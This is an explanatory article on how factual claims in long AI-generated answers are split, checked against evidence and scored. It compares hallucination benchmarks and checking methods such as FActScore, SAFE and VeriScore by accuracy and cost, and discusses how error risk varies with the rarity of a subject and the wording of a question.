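# Verification policies for factual claims in long AI-generated text

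## What is an unsupported claim, and how common are they in long answers?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. It composes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A long answer can contain a dozen or more statements of fact, and some may have no evidence to support them. Developers and researchers therefore add a second step, in which a person or another program (a checker) compares the statements with evidence. A verification policy sets which statements are checked, how thoroughly, and what happens after the verdict.

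Take an invented case. A user asks who Ilse Varnholt was, and a model writes:

> Ilse Varnholt was a hydrologist from Aarhus. She joined Denmark's flood service in 1958 and led its forecasting office for eleven years. In 1972 she published *Snowmelt and Rivers*.

A claim is a statement in an answer that evidence could show to be true or false. "Varnholt was an inspiring colleague" would hardly qualify. An atomic claim carries one piece of information, and these three sentences contain about six atomic claims. Evidence is whatever material the checker consults. Suppose the checker finds an obituary, the flood service's staff list and a library catalogue.

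| Atomic claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Varnholt was a hydrologist | Obituary: "the hydrologist Ilse Varnholt" | Supported |
| She came from Aarhus | No mention of her home town | Not enough evidence |
| She joined the flood service in 1958 | Staff list: joined 1958 | Supported |
| She led its forecasting office for eleven years | Staff list: head of forecasting, 1966–1977 | Supported |
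| She wrote *Snowmelt and Rivers* | Catalogue: author, I. Varnholt | Supported |
| The book came out in 1972 | Catalogue: first edition 1976 | Refuted |

A claim is supported if the evidence backs it, refuted if the evidence contradicts it, and labeled "not enough evidence" if the evidence does neither. "Unsupported" covers the last two verdicts, so it includes both a date that the evidence contradicts and a home town that the evidence doesn't confirm.

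### False, unsupported and unfaithful

If Varnholt did come from Aarhus, the second claim is true but stays unsupported until the checker finds evidence for it, such as a school register with her name in it. Whether a claim is supported, unlike whether it is true, depends partly on where the checker looked. Checkers therefore usually find more unsupported claims than false ones, and a poor search raises the number of unsupported claims further.

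Departing from a supplied document is another kind of fault. Suppose the user had pasted in a publisher's leaflet that misprints the year as 1972 and asked for a summary. A summary that gave the year as 1972 would be faithful to the leaflet but false, and one that gave it as 1976 would be true but unfaithful. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) uses the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name correctly answers "who held the office according to this document?" but not "who holds it today?". Some measurements cover only this kind of faithfulness. For instance, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a public ranking, run by the company Vectara since 2023, of how well models stick to documents they receive.

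Researchers call much of this "hallucination", but they define the word differently. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers, uses it for output supported by neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents it is given, and excludes reasoning errors and outdated training data. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) includes logical inconsistency, so the same sentence could count as a hallucination in one study and not in the other.

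### Why models write them, and why readers miss them

A wrong year in a biography reads just as precisely as the right year one sentence earlier, so a reader can't spot the error from the wording. A citation may not help much either. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model cites the correct paper for SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper says the answers should not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error. Outdated facts are just as hard to spot. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the responses to 22 of the questions. Many of the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented a rule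 from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

One cause of unsupported claims is a model's basic training, which teaches it to favor likely tokens (words or pieces of words). Kim and colleagues blame this priority of likelihood over accuracy. For example, any year in the 1970s is a likely continuation of "Varnholt published her book in", even if it is the wrong year.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) argues that tests also encourage models to guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Developers who train or select models for high scores on such tests therefore favour models that guess. If the test also subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing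 raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

Guessing causes the most errors on facts that appear rarely in the training text. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions about artworks and research papers. Some of these works were invented, and others were real but obscure (art by lesser-known artists in local galleries, papers with fewer than 50 citations). The models tended to decline questions about the invented works and to answer questions about the obscure ones incorrectly. The researchers suspect that the training data contains enough about an obscure work for a model to attempt an answer, but not enough for it to get the answer right. That seems plausible, though the experiment did not examine the training data.

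Some errors probably come from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Physicians who audited the errors that remained in the medical tests of Kim and colleagues attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing.

### Error rates in long answers

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, approximates a user who asks a hard question and then keeps asking. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the first two answers, a second model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims as it answers.

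For each of the three non-programming subjects, the researchers drew 100 conversations and up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model and subject. An automatic checker searched the web for each claim and opened the full text of sources, including PDFs, to check whether the cited source exists as described and whether its content supports the claim. It counted a claim that failed either check as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for those the checker examined the whole answer and marked it as bad if it contained even one non-existent package, function or argument.

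These are the rates for two of the strongest models in the comparison, with and without access to web search:

| Model | Legal (% of claims) | Research (% of claims) | Medical (% of claims) | Programming (% of answers) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning mode | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
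| Same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped a lot on research and medicine, but it made no difference for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming with it. The averages mix a share of claims with a share of answers, so they should be read with some care. Without the programming column, the average with search rises from 38.2% to about 46% for GPT-5.2 but hardly changes for Opus 4.5.

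Search mainly reduced invented references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Claims that went beyond what the source contained were much more persistent. Even with search, their share was 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, which would explain part of this.

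Rates rose in later turns, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, as models built on their own earlier text. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rates. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, and then 33.5% and 25.7% as the effort increased, while Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% throughout. With more effort, both models also cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

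These numbers come from deliberately hard questions and cover only claims that come with a citation, and a true statement attached to the wrong paper counts as a failure. They therefore don't show that a third of what chatbots write is false. The checker also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims from ten research answers, its verdicts on content matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time (the annotators matched each other 92.5% of the time), so perhaps one content verdict in eight is open to dispute. Rates are much lower on easier questions. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family, without web search, on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics.

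The gap matters to anyone who has to check the output. The annotated answers contained about twelve claims each. If 30% of claims are unsupported, an answer of that length contains three or four unsupported claims on average. At 1%, about one answer in nine would contain any, assuming errors are independent.

### Short-answer scores and their denominators

The models in the HalluHard table date from 2025, and the most recent public figures for their successors come from short questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models for single facts in business, law, health, software and other fields. The October 2026 edition of its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67 on a scale from −100 to 100. The net score adds for correct answers, subtracts for wrong ones and ignores refusals. Progress has been fast. When Artificial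 Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and the current edition has dropped the questions that had become too easy.

The same page reports a "hallucination rate", which is lowest, at about 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. This figure is not comparable with HalluHard's 30% because the two percentages have different denominators. HalluHard divides unsupported claims by all the claims it checked. Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Its rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, comes just behind the two Geminis with 8%, which it can achieve by declining often. Fable 5.2 has the best score on the board but a much higher hallucination rate. Its net score of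 67 with 79% correct implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, and 12 of the remaining 21 points is a rate of roughly 57%.

The rate for the Varnholt biography varies widely with the method of counting. Of its six claims, one is refuted (17%) and two are unsupported (33%). If the answer is judged as a whole, as in HalluHard's programming section, it is bad (100%). If the six claims were instead six short questions, and the model gave the same five correct facts and the same wrong year, the rate by the Artificial Analysis formula would be 100%, because the only response that is not correct is a wrong one. If the model had declined the question about the year, the rate would be 0%.

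Developers' own figures have the same problem and can also be unstable. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes and kept adjusting the number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination tests on another different sample, cases that users had flagged. None of these figures gives the share of unsupported claims in a long answer by a current model. HalluHard measures something close to that share, but for older models and hard questions.

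### Tools for checking, and two kinds of policy

Four tools recur in work on checking. Web retrieval sends a query to a search engine and passes the results to the checker as evidence, either as short snippets or full pages. It can supply information the model never had, such as the library catalogue's date for Varnholt's book.

A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. It is often small and needs little compute. Given "first edition 1976" and "the book came out in 1972", it should output "contradiction". The three outcomes correspond to supported, refuted and not enough evidence, but the verdict is unreliable if the retrieved text is poor.

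Token probability is available without any search. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A low probability for the "1972" it wrote may be a sign of guesswork, or it may just mean that there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the year changes. Huang notes that disagreement between samples is informative, but agreement doesn't independently confirm the answer, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

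Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a checker gives 100 claims a 90% chance of being right and about 90 of them are, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident, and a rule that skips checking claims at that level will let through three times as many errors as its designer expected.

A uniform policy gives every claim the same check. SAFE, a widely used checker that Fan and colleagues describe, runs five rounds of search per claim. The Varnholt biography therefore takes thirty rounds, including five to confirm that she was a hydrologist. A selective policy varies the check with a claim's estimated risk, difficulty or importance. HalluHard's checker does this in a limited way, by stopping once the evidence seems sufficient or after five rounds. A more selective policy would decide how much to check each claim before the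 first search, so it could skip her profession and search more for the year. It would need a risk signal, a number available in advance that estimates how likely each claim is to be wrong.

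## How is a long answer checked claim by claim, and what does it cost?

Most automatic checkers handle a long answer in much the same way. A language model splits the text into claims, a search gathers evidence for each claim, and a model compares the two. Researchers call this "decompose-then-verify". Suppose the Varnholt biography had one more sentence at the end, "Her patience inspired a generation of forecasters". A typical checker would go through these steps:

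1. Split the text into claims. The sentence about the flood service becomes "She joined Denmark's flood service in 1958" and "She led its forecasting office for eleven years".
2. Make each claim self-contained. A search for "She led its forecasting office" would find nothing useful, so a model rewrites the claim as "Ilse Varnholt led the forecasting office of Denmark's flood service for eleven years". The technical name for this is decontextualization.
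3. Drop whatever evidence could not settle. The sentence about her patience goes, which leaves six claims.
4. Search for evidence on each of the six.
5. Judge each claim against the results, which gives the same verdicts as before.
6. Add up the verdicts. Four of six claims are supported, so the answer scores 67%.

Methods differ mainly in how they carry out these steps, and some merge or skip a few of them.

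### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

The pattern comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and compared the results with Wikipedia. They checked atomic claims (their term is "atomic facts") instead of whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A model split the text into claims, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers labeled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each and scored 58% on average.

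Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version, which estimated the human scores with an error below 2%. They ran it on 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

Biographies are easy to check because they contain few opinions, their claims are short, and Wikipedia covers many of the people. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out two problems with using FActScore on other text. FActScore leaves pronouns unresolved, so one of its claims begins "His notable film credits include". It also extracts everything, including examples and hypotheticals that no evidence could confirm.

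SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added two steps after the split. A model rewrites each claim to resolve vague references, then decides whether the claim is relevant to the question. For each relevant claim, a model writes up to five search queries, using the results of each to write the next, and then gives a verdict.

VeriScore, also from 2024, removed the rewriting and relevance steps. Its extractor processes one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after as context, so it can replace "she" with a name as it extracts the claim. It extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with details such as time and place that identify it. This excludes advice, opinions and fiction. The extractor found 2.31 such claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations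 of non-fiction books, compared with 0.03 in stories. VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query and retrieves up to ten results.

Three human raters compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments. To save time and money, the researchers left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked but also removes some good ones.

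VeriScore uses two verdicts instead of the three used so far in this text. When annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and only 3% contradicted. Song and colleagues therefore merged the inconclusive and contradicted claims into "unsupported".

The method is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on training models for long answers, uses VeriScore as its main metric and runs it with GPT-5.

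### Turning verdicts into a score

FActScore reports factual precision. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

This favors short answers. A model that wrote only "Ilse Varnholt was a hydrologist" would score 100%, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by saying less. SAFE's metric, F1@K, adds a measure of recall, meaning how much of the expected information the answer supplies. K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

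$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low. It is zero if no claim is supported. With K set to 10, four invented answers about Varnholt would score as follows:

| Answer | S | N | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
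| The biography above | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| A fuller biography | 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A very long biography | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The two longest answers get the same score, although one contains twenty unsupported claims and the other five. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "verbosity blindspot", because padding no longer lowers an answer's score once the answer has K supported claims.

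The score also depends heavily on K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in each domain, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for prompts from users' ChatGPT conversations. The six-claim biography would score 0.25 with a K of 26 and 0.47 with a K of 11. Adding wordier models to the comparison could raise K and so lower the score of an unchanged answer.

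Several groups have tried to fix the recall term. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed K is too low for complex questions and too high for simple ones. They collect a list of reference facts for each question, either from highly rated Reddit answers or from the supported claims of four strong models, and count how many the answer contains. This seems better in principle, though a list built from models' answers will lack anything that all four models left out.

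Wan and colleagues instead have people count the claims in each answer, and penalize a supported-claim count above or below that number. This removes the reward for padding, but people have to do the counting, so the method suits a fixed test better than new text.

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster descendant of VeriScore whose recall term counts all verifiable claims rather than only the supported ones. With K at 10, the biography's two unsupported claims raise its recall from 0.4 to 0.6 and its score from 0.50 to 0.63, which is odd for a measure of factuality.

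None of these formulas weights claims by importance, so a wrong dose in a medical answer counts no more than a wrong publication year. Min and colleagues list equal weight as an assumption. They also assume that whether a claim is supported is never debatable and that the sources don't contradict each other.

### How splitting goes wrong

Each later step depends on the list of claims, and the list is often poor. Wan and colleagues went through the 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one 19-sentence answer and judged 39 of them (68%) to be faulty. They sort such failures into three kinds, with examples from SAFE's output:

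| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable claim | "The implications are significant" | The checker spends searches on something it cannot settle |
| Redundant claim | "A priori knowledge is justified using reason", then the same "using logic" | The answer pays twice for one statement, which also counts twice in the score |
| Missing claim | The relevance check deleted a definition of a priori knowledge | Nobody checks the statement |

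A missing claim is the most serious of these problems for catching errors, because later searches can't recover it. Some claims are missed because the extractor reads one sentence at a time. If an answer describes the two steps of a process several sentences apart, no single sentence contains the claim that there are two steps, so the extractor misses it.

The 68% figure comes from a single answer, judged by people who were building a competing method, so I would not expect two thirds of SAFE's claims to be faulty in general. In the VeriFact study, four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers. They found that 12.7% of the claims were incomplete and that SAFE missed an average of 1.24 claims per answer, while extracting about 24.5. They didn't count redundant claims, which Wan and colleagues consider the most common failure, so the two results are compatible.

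*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found yet another ranking by comparing each method's claims with a list that people had approved for the same answers. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, SAFE scored 57, VeriScore 47 and FActScore 31. Claims were matched by similarity of wording, which penalizes good paraphrases, so these scores don't settle which method splits best. They do suggest that the 93% preference for VeriScore's claims isn't enough on its own to judge the methods.

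### Attempts to repair the claims

When a claim is incomplete, the checker judges a statement that the answer didn't make. In an example from the VeriFact study, an answer says that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewelry disappeared. SAFE's claim includes the drop but omits the condition about jewelry demand. About half of the incomplete claims in that study were missing a condition, and 38% contained an ambiguous reference.

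VeriFact adds a repair step after SAFE's method splits the answer into claims. Three language models check for incomplete and missing claims, and another prompt rewrites or adds a claim wherever at least one of the three flags a problem. A single model agreed rather poorly with the human annotators, but the three together found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones. False alarms do little harm to the claims, but each requires another model call. Liu and colleagues report 19% fewer incomplete claims than the best competing method, and 37% fewer missing claims than before the repair.

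*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that tries to avoid misreading sentences when it extracts claims. It first selects the verifiable part of each sentence, then checks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentence into claims. If a sentence has two plausible readings and the context doesn't favor one, Claimify extracts nothing from it, even if other parts of the sentence are clear. With the three models tested, this removed at most 5.4% of sentences. That loss is acceptable for a fact-checking score, but a policy meant to protect readers would need another way to handle those sentences.

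Metropolitansky and Larson also propose testing whether a claim has enough context by adding the missing context and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations, and the extracted claim is only that he "supports government regulations". A search might find that he opposes healthcare regulations, and the checker would then reject a claim that was correct in context. By contrast, a claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount doesn't need to describe the court further, because only one court fits.

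It is less clear how small a claim should be. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into a claim about each state, or further, into claims such as "California exists". Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that checkers differ in the claim size they handle best. One small checker, based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieved evidence, had the highest confidence on claims with two pieces of information, rather than one, which is FActScore's target. The researchers trained a program to decide whether to split each claim further, and rewarded it when the checker's confidence rose. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points on average. All the checkers tested were small and are now old, so the best claim size for a current model may well be different.

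*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps context and detail in one structure. It stores a core statement as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details as separate qualifiers. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" is a core statement, with "2026" and "excluding overseas departments" as its qualifiers. The checker searches for the whole claim but judges each part separately, so if the year is wrong, it marks one of the three units wrong rather than the entire claim.

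The same Varnholt biography, checked against the same evidence, can get different scores depending on how it is split into claims. VeriScore would probably keep "Varnholt published *Snowmelt and Rivers* in 1972" as one claim, which fails because of the year, so three of five claims are supported (60%). The six-way split gives 67%. TriQua would count eight units, including the dates and the eleven years as qualifiers, and find six supported (75%).

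On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore using the same model. The gain is small, and the human scores were based on atomic claims, which probably favors a method with finer units.

### Short snippets and long pages

A well-formed claim can still fail for lack of evidence. Many checkers read only the snippets on a search results page. Wan and colleagues found that these snippets averaged 23.75 words and were often cut off mid-sentence, while the full web pages averaged about 7,054 words.

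One example is the claim "The global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015". VeriScore's snippets contained scattered growth figures, mostly for other years, and its verdict was "not enough evidence". FaStfact opened the pages and found a table of yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. Its checker calculated that yearly growth ranged from 14% to 59% and rejected the claim. The claim is also wrong if it refers to compound annual growth, which was about 37%.

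Some claims are hard to settle from search snippets, no matter how many there are. Song and colleagues describe one about Japanese people encountering stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The two never appeared together in the search results, so VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported. The researchers searched extensively themselves and couldn't settle it either.

More text can make a weak checker worse, however. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini ten snippets, twenty snippets, or passages from five full pages. Without a second round of checking, it caught 16%, 11% and 9% of the unsupported sentences respectively. They suggest that irrelevant material in the longer evidence interfered with its judgment. FaStfact tries to limit this problem by passing on only the passages that best match the claim. Opening full pages therefore helps when the right passage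 reaches the checker.

### Counting calls and searches

The amount of work needed to check an answer depends mostly on the number of claims. For an answer with N sentences and M claims, a checker that sends q queries per claim makes M × q searches. It also needs model calls (single requests to a language model) to extract and judge the claims. The table applies Wan and colleagues' formulas and VeriFastScore's design to the Varnholt biography, which has three sentences and six claims.

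| Method | Model calls | Web searches | Calls for Varnholt | Searches for Varnholt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | N + M | 0 (searches a local copy of Wikipedia) | 9 | 0 |
| SAFE, five queries per claim | N + (3 + q)M | qM | 51 | 30 |
| VeriScore, one query per claim | N + M | qM | 9 | 6 |
| VeriFastScore | 1 | N | 1 | 3 |

SAFE is expensive because it makes many calls to check each claim. Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 for a single relevant claim: two to rewrite it and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to the search engine, and one for the verdict.

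VeriScore is cheaper but still slow. Rajendhran and colleagues report that a typical answer, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, requires 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 model calls for verdicts. These 60 steps take about 100 seconds. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to check 400 GPT-4o answers by prompting commercial models, or about $2.60 per answer. That is not far below the $4 that Min and colleagues paid for each human-checked biography, although the answers and tasks differ. Song and colleagues then trained smaller open models to do the work, which reduced the cost, but extracting the claims from 400 answers still took about four hours on one graphics card.

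VeriFastScore saves most of this time by reordering the steps. It searches for each sentence as written, before extracting any claims, and pools the snippets into about 4,000 tokens of evidence. A single model with 8 billion parameters then reads the answer and the evidence and lists all the claims with their verdicts. Rajendhran and colleagues report a 6.6-fold speedup, though the average times they list, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply a factor of about 4.5. Search fees fell by 39%.

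VeriFastScore agreed with VeriScore on 66% of claims, gave a different verdict on 18%, and missed 15%. Averaging over many answers partly cancels out errors, and the two methods ranked twelve models similarly (their scores had a correlation of 0.94). VeriFastScore therefore looks adequate for comparing models, but much less so for deciding whether to remove a particular sentence. VeriScore also makes mistakes, so VeriFastScore may be right in some of the cases where they disagree.

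The number of searches per answer varies with the text and the setup. Zheng and colleagues recorded an average of 107 for SAFE, 19 for VeriScore and 16 for VeriFastScore. Many of the searches for related claims returned the same pages.

### FaStfact's comparison of tokens and accuracy

Token counts are a better guide to price than call counts, since some calls are much longer than others and providers usually charge by the token. Wan and colleagues compared five methods, all using the same underlying model, on FaStfact-Bench, a set of 400 answers that four models wrote to 100 questions. The answers average 465 words, and ten annotators reviewed their claims and verdicts. The FaStfact method extracts claims from long stretches of text at once and skips the search for claims the model is already confident about.

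The human annotations gave an average score of 0.792 on the researchers' version of F1@K.

| Method | Tokens per answer | Average score | Distance from human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 4,480 | 0.987 | 0.195 |
| FaStfact | 5,615 | 0.780 | 0.012 |
| ExpertQA (FActScore with Google Search) | 7,893 | 0.919 | 0.127 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 0.899 | 0.107 |
| SAFE | 49,622 | 0.960 | 0.168 |

FacTool, a checker from 2023, used the fewest tokens and was the least accurate. But using more tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy. SAFE used eleven times as many as FacTool, and its score was only slightly closer to the human score. All four of the older methods gave scores that were too high.

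FaStfact's distance of 0.012 from the human score probably makes it look more accurate than it is. The annotators corrected FaStfact's own output, so the human list of claims starts from its way of splitting the text. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the average. On biographies, FaStfact gave 0.677 where the human score was 0.522, and on the open-ended questions from a test called HelloBench, it gave 0.774 where the human score was 0.889. Across the five groups of questions, the typical gap is about 0.07, which is still respectable but not far below VeriScore's overall 0.107.

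Wang and colleagues, who were also developing a competing method, measured token use on 380 of these answers with GPT-4o-mini. The order was the same, but the differences were smaller. FaStfact used about 22,800 tokens per answer, VeriScore 30,800 and SAFE 58,900. SAFE made only one search per claim in this run, so its full procedure would use more tokens.

They also matched each method's claims to the sentences that contained a verifiable claim. Depending on the group of questions, FaStfact reached a verdict on 73–90% of those sentences, while SAFE covered at least 98%. On two sets of scientific answers, FaStfact's coverage fell to 33% and 18%, against more than 90% for SAFE. Coverage was often much higher with other models, so the low coverage may be partly due to GPT-4o-mini. But in this comparison, some of FaStfact's saving came from leaving sentences unchecked.

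## Does the risk of error differ from claim to claim?

A selective policy saves effort only if some claims are more likely to be wrong than others. If all six claims in the Varnholt biography had the same 30% chance of being wrong, carefully choosing which two to check would work no better than picking two at random.

Choosing which claims to check within an answer makes sense only if some of them are riskier than others. Suppose a model writes ten answers of ten claims each, and the average claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. In one case, five answers cover famous people, with a 2% risk for every claim, and five cover obscure people, with an 18% risk for every claim. In the other case, each answer contains five claims at 2% and five at 18%. In both cases, the 50 riskier claims contain nine of the ten expected errors. A policy can target those claims in the first case by picking the riskier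 answers, but in the second it has to pick claims within each answer. Much of the published evidence concerns differences in risk between answers.

### Rare subjects

Models make far more unsupported claims about obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Each answer contained roughly 25 to 34 claims. They ranked the subjects in each category by views of their English Wikipedia pages in 2024 and divided each ranking into three tiers with equal total views. The top tier is small, with only 81 rivers, including the Yangtze and the Rio Grande. The bottom tier includes subjects such as the River Yare and the Moskvitch 402.

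A small model then checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia page. The table gives the share of supported claims in the English answers, first for the most popular tier and then the least popular. In the last column, the checker could also use Wikipedia search results.

| Subject | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5 | GPT-5, more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 58% → 25% | 61% → 27% | 74% → 50% | 66% → 53% |
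| Disasters | 72% → 43% | 74% → 42% | 88% → 63% | 76% → 62% |
| Cars | 53% → 32% | 58% → 35% | 77% → 63% | 67% → 59% |

Precision roughly halves for the two small models and falls less for GPT-5, which Braslavski and colleagues describe as slightly more robust. But a checker is looking for unsupported claims, and on disasters their share about triples for GPT-5, from 12% to 37%, while it about doubles for Llama, from 28% to 57%. A better model makes fewer errors overall, but rarity may be just as useful for finding them as it is with a weaker model.

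Part of the gap probably comes from the evidence, since obscure subjects have short Wikipedia pages. With more evidence, GPT-5's gap on rivers shrinks from 24 points to 13, but mostly because its score on popular rivers drops. The extra passages may distract the checker. Comparing river lengths with Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia, avoids this problem. GPT-5's typical error (root mean square) was 51 km for the most popular rivers and 99 km for the least popular, even though popular rivers are generally longer. Llama's error rose from 84 km to 223 km. Wikidata also has errors (it listed the Chicago River at 1.6 miles instead of 156), but the effect of rarity seems real.

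### Hard prompts and risky topics

The risk of error also depends on how the question is worded. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 10,156 prompts, built at Meta, that ask for specific details, such as the challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as coach of Cape Town City FC. Six models answered with the help of retrieved passages, and human annotators checked the claims in 100 sentences per model. About 25% of the claims were not factual on the full set and about 40% on a "hard" subset of 421 prompts, compared with about 15% on the hard part of an older set, FactBench, and 10% on LongFact.

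Some of this gap comes from how the prompts were chosen. Chen and colleagues kept only prompts on which Llama models scored below 60%, and picked the hard subset because Claude and GPT models scored around 50% on it. The results show that risk can differ fourfold between sets of prompts, but not how much it varies across the questions people normally ask. The researchers also replaced some hard prompts with simple questions about the people and things those prompts mentioned. Precision rose but stayed below the level of the older sets, so the models seem to lack basic knowledge of these subjects as well as the requested details.

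False assumptions in a question are another source of risk. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which retrieve legal texts and pass them to a model. One question asks how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems accept the premise and build on it. On expert-written GDPR questions, all six systems made unsupported claims in a larger share of answers when the premise was false than on general research questions. With GPT-5 and keyword search, for example, the share was 31% for false-premise questions and 16% for general ones. On civil law, only four of the six did worse on false premises.

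Differences between topics can look larger than they are, especially when few examples cover each topic. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), a study of 400 real dialogues, reports hallucinations in 31.4% of replies overall, but a rate of 60% for math problems and for questions about dates and calendars. The dialogues cover more than ten topics, so each rate rests on a small number of them. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) has a larger sample, about 4,000 Arabic answers in four domains, with rates from 35% to 50%. The association between domain and hallucination is statistically beyond doubt but weak. Cramér's V is 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that the domain accounts for only about 1.3% of the variance in whether an answer contains a hallucination. A policy based only on the domain would hardly do better than chance at picking out the bad answers.

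All of these are properties of the question or its subject, and a system can often recognize them before the model starts writing. They may justify a closer check of the whole answer, but they don't show which of its claims to check.

### Kinds of fact

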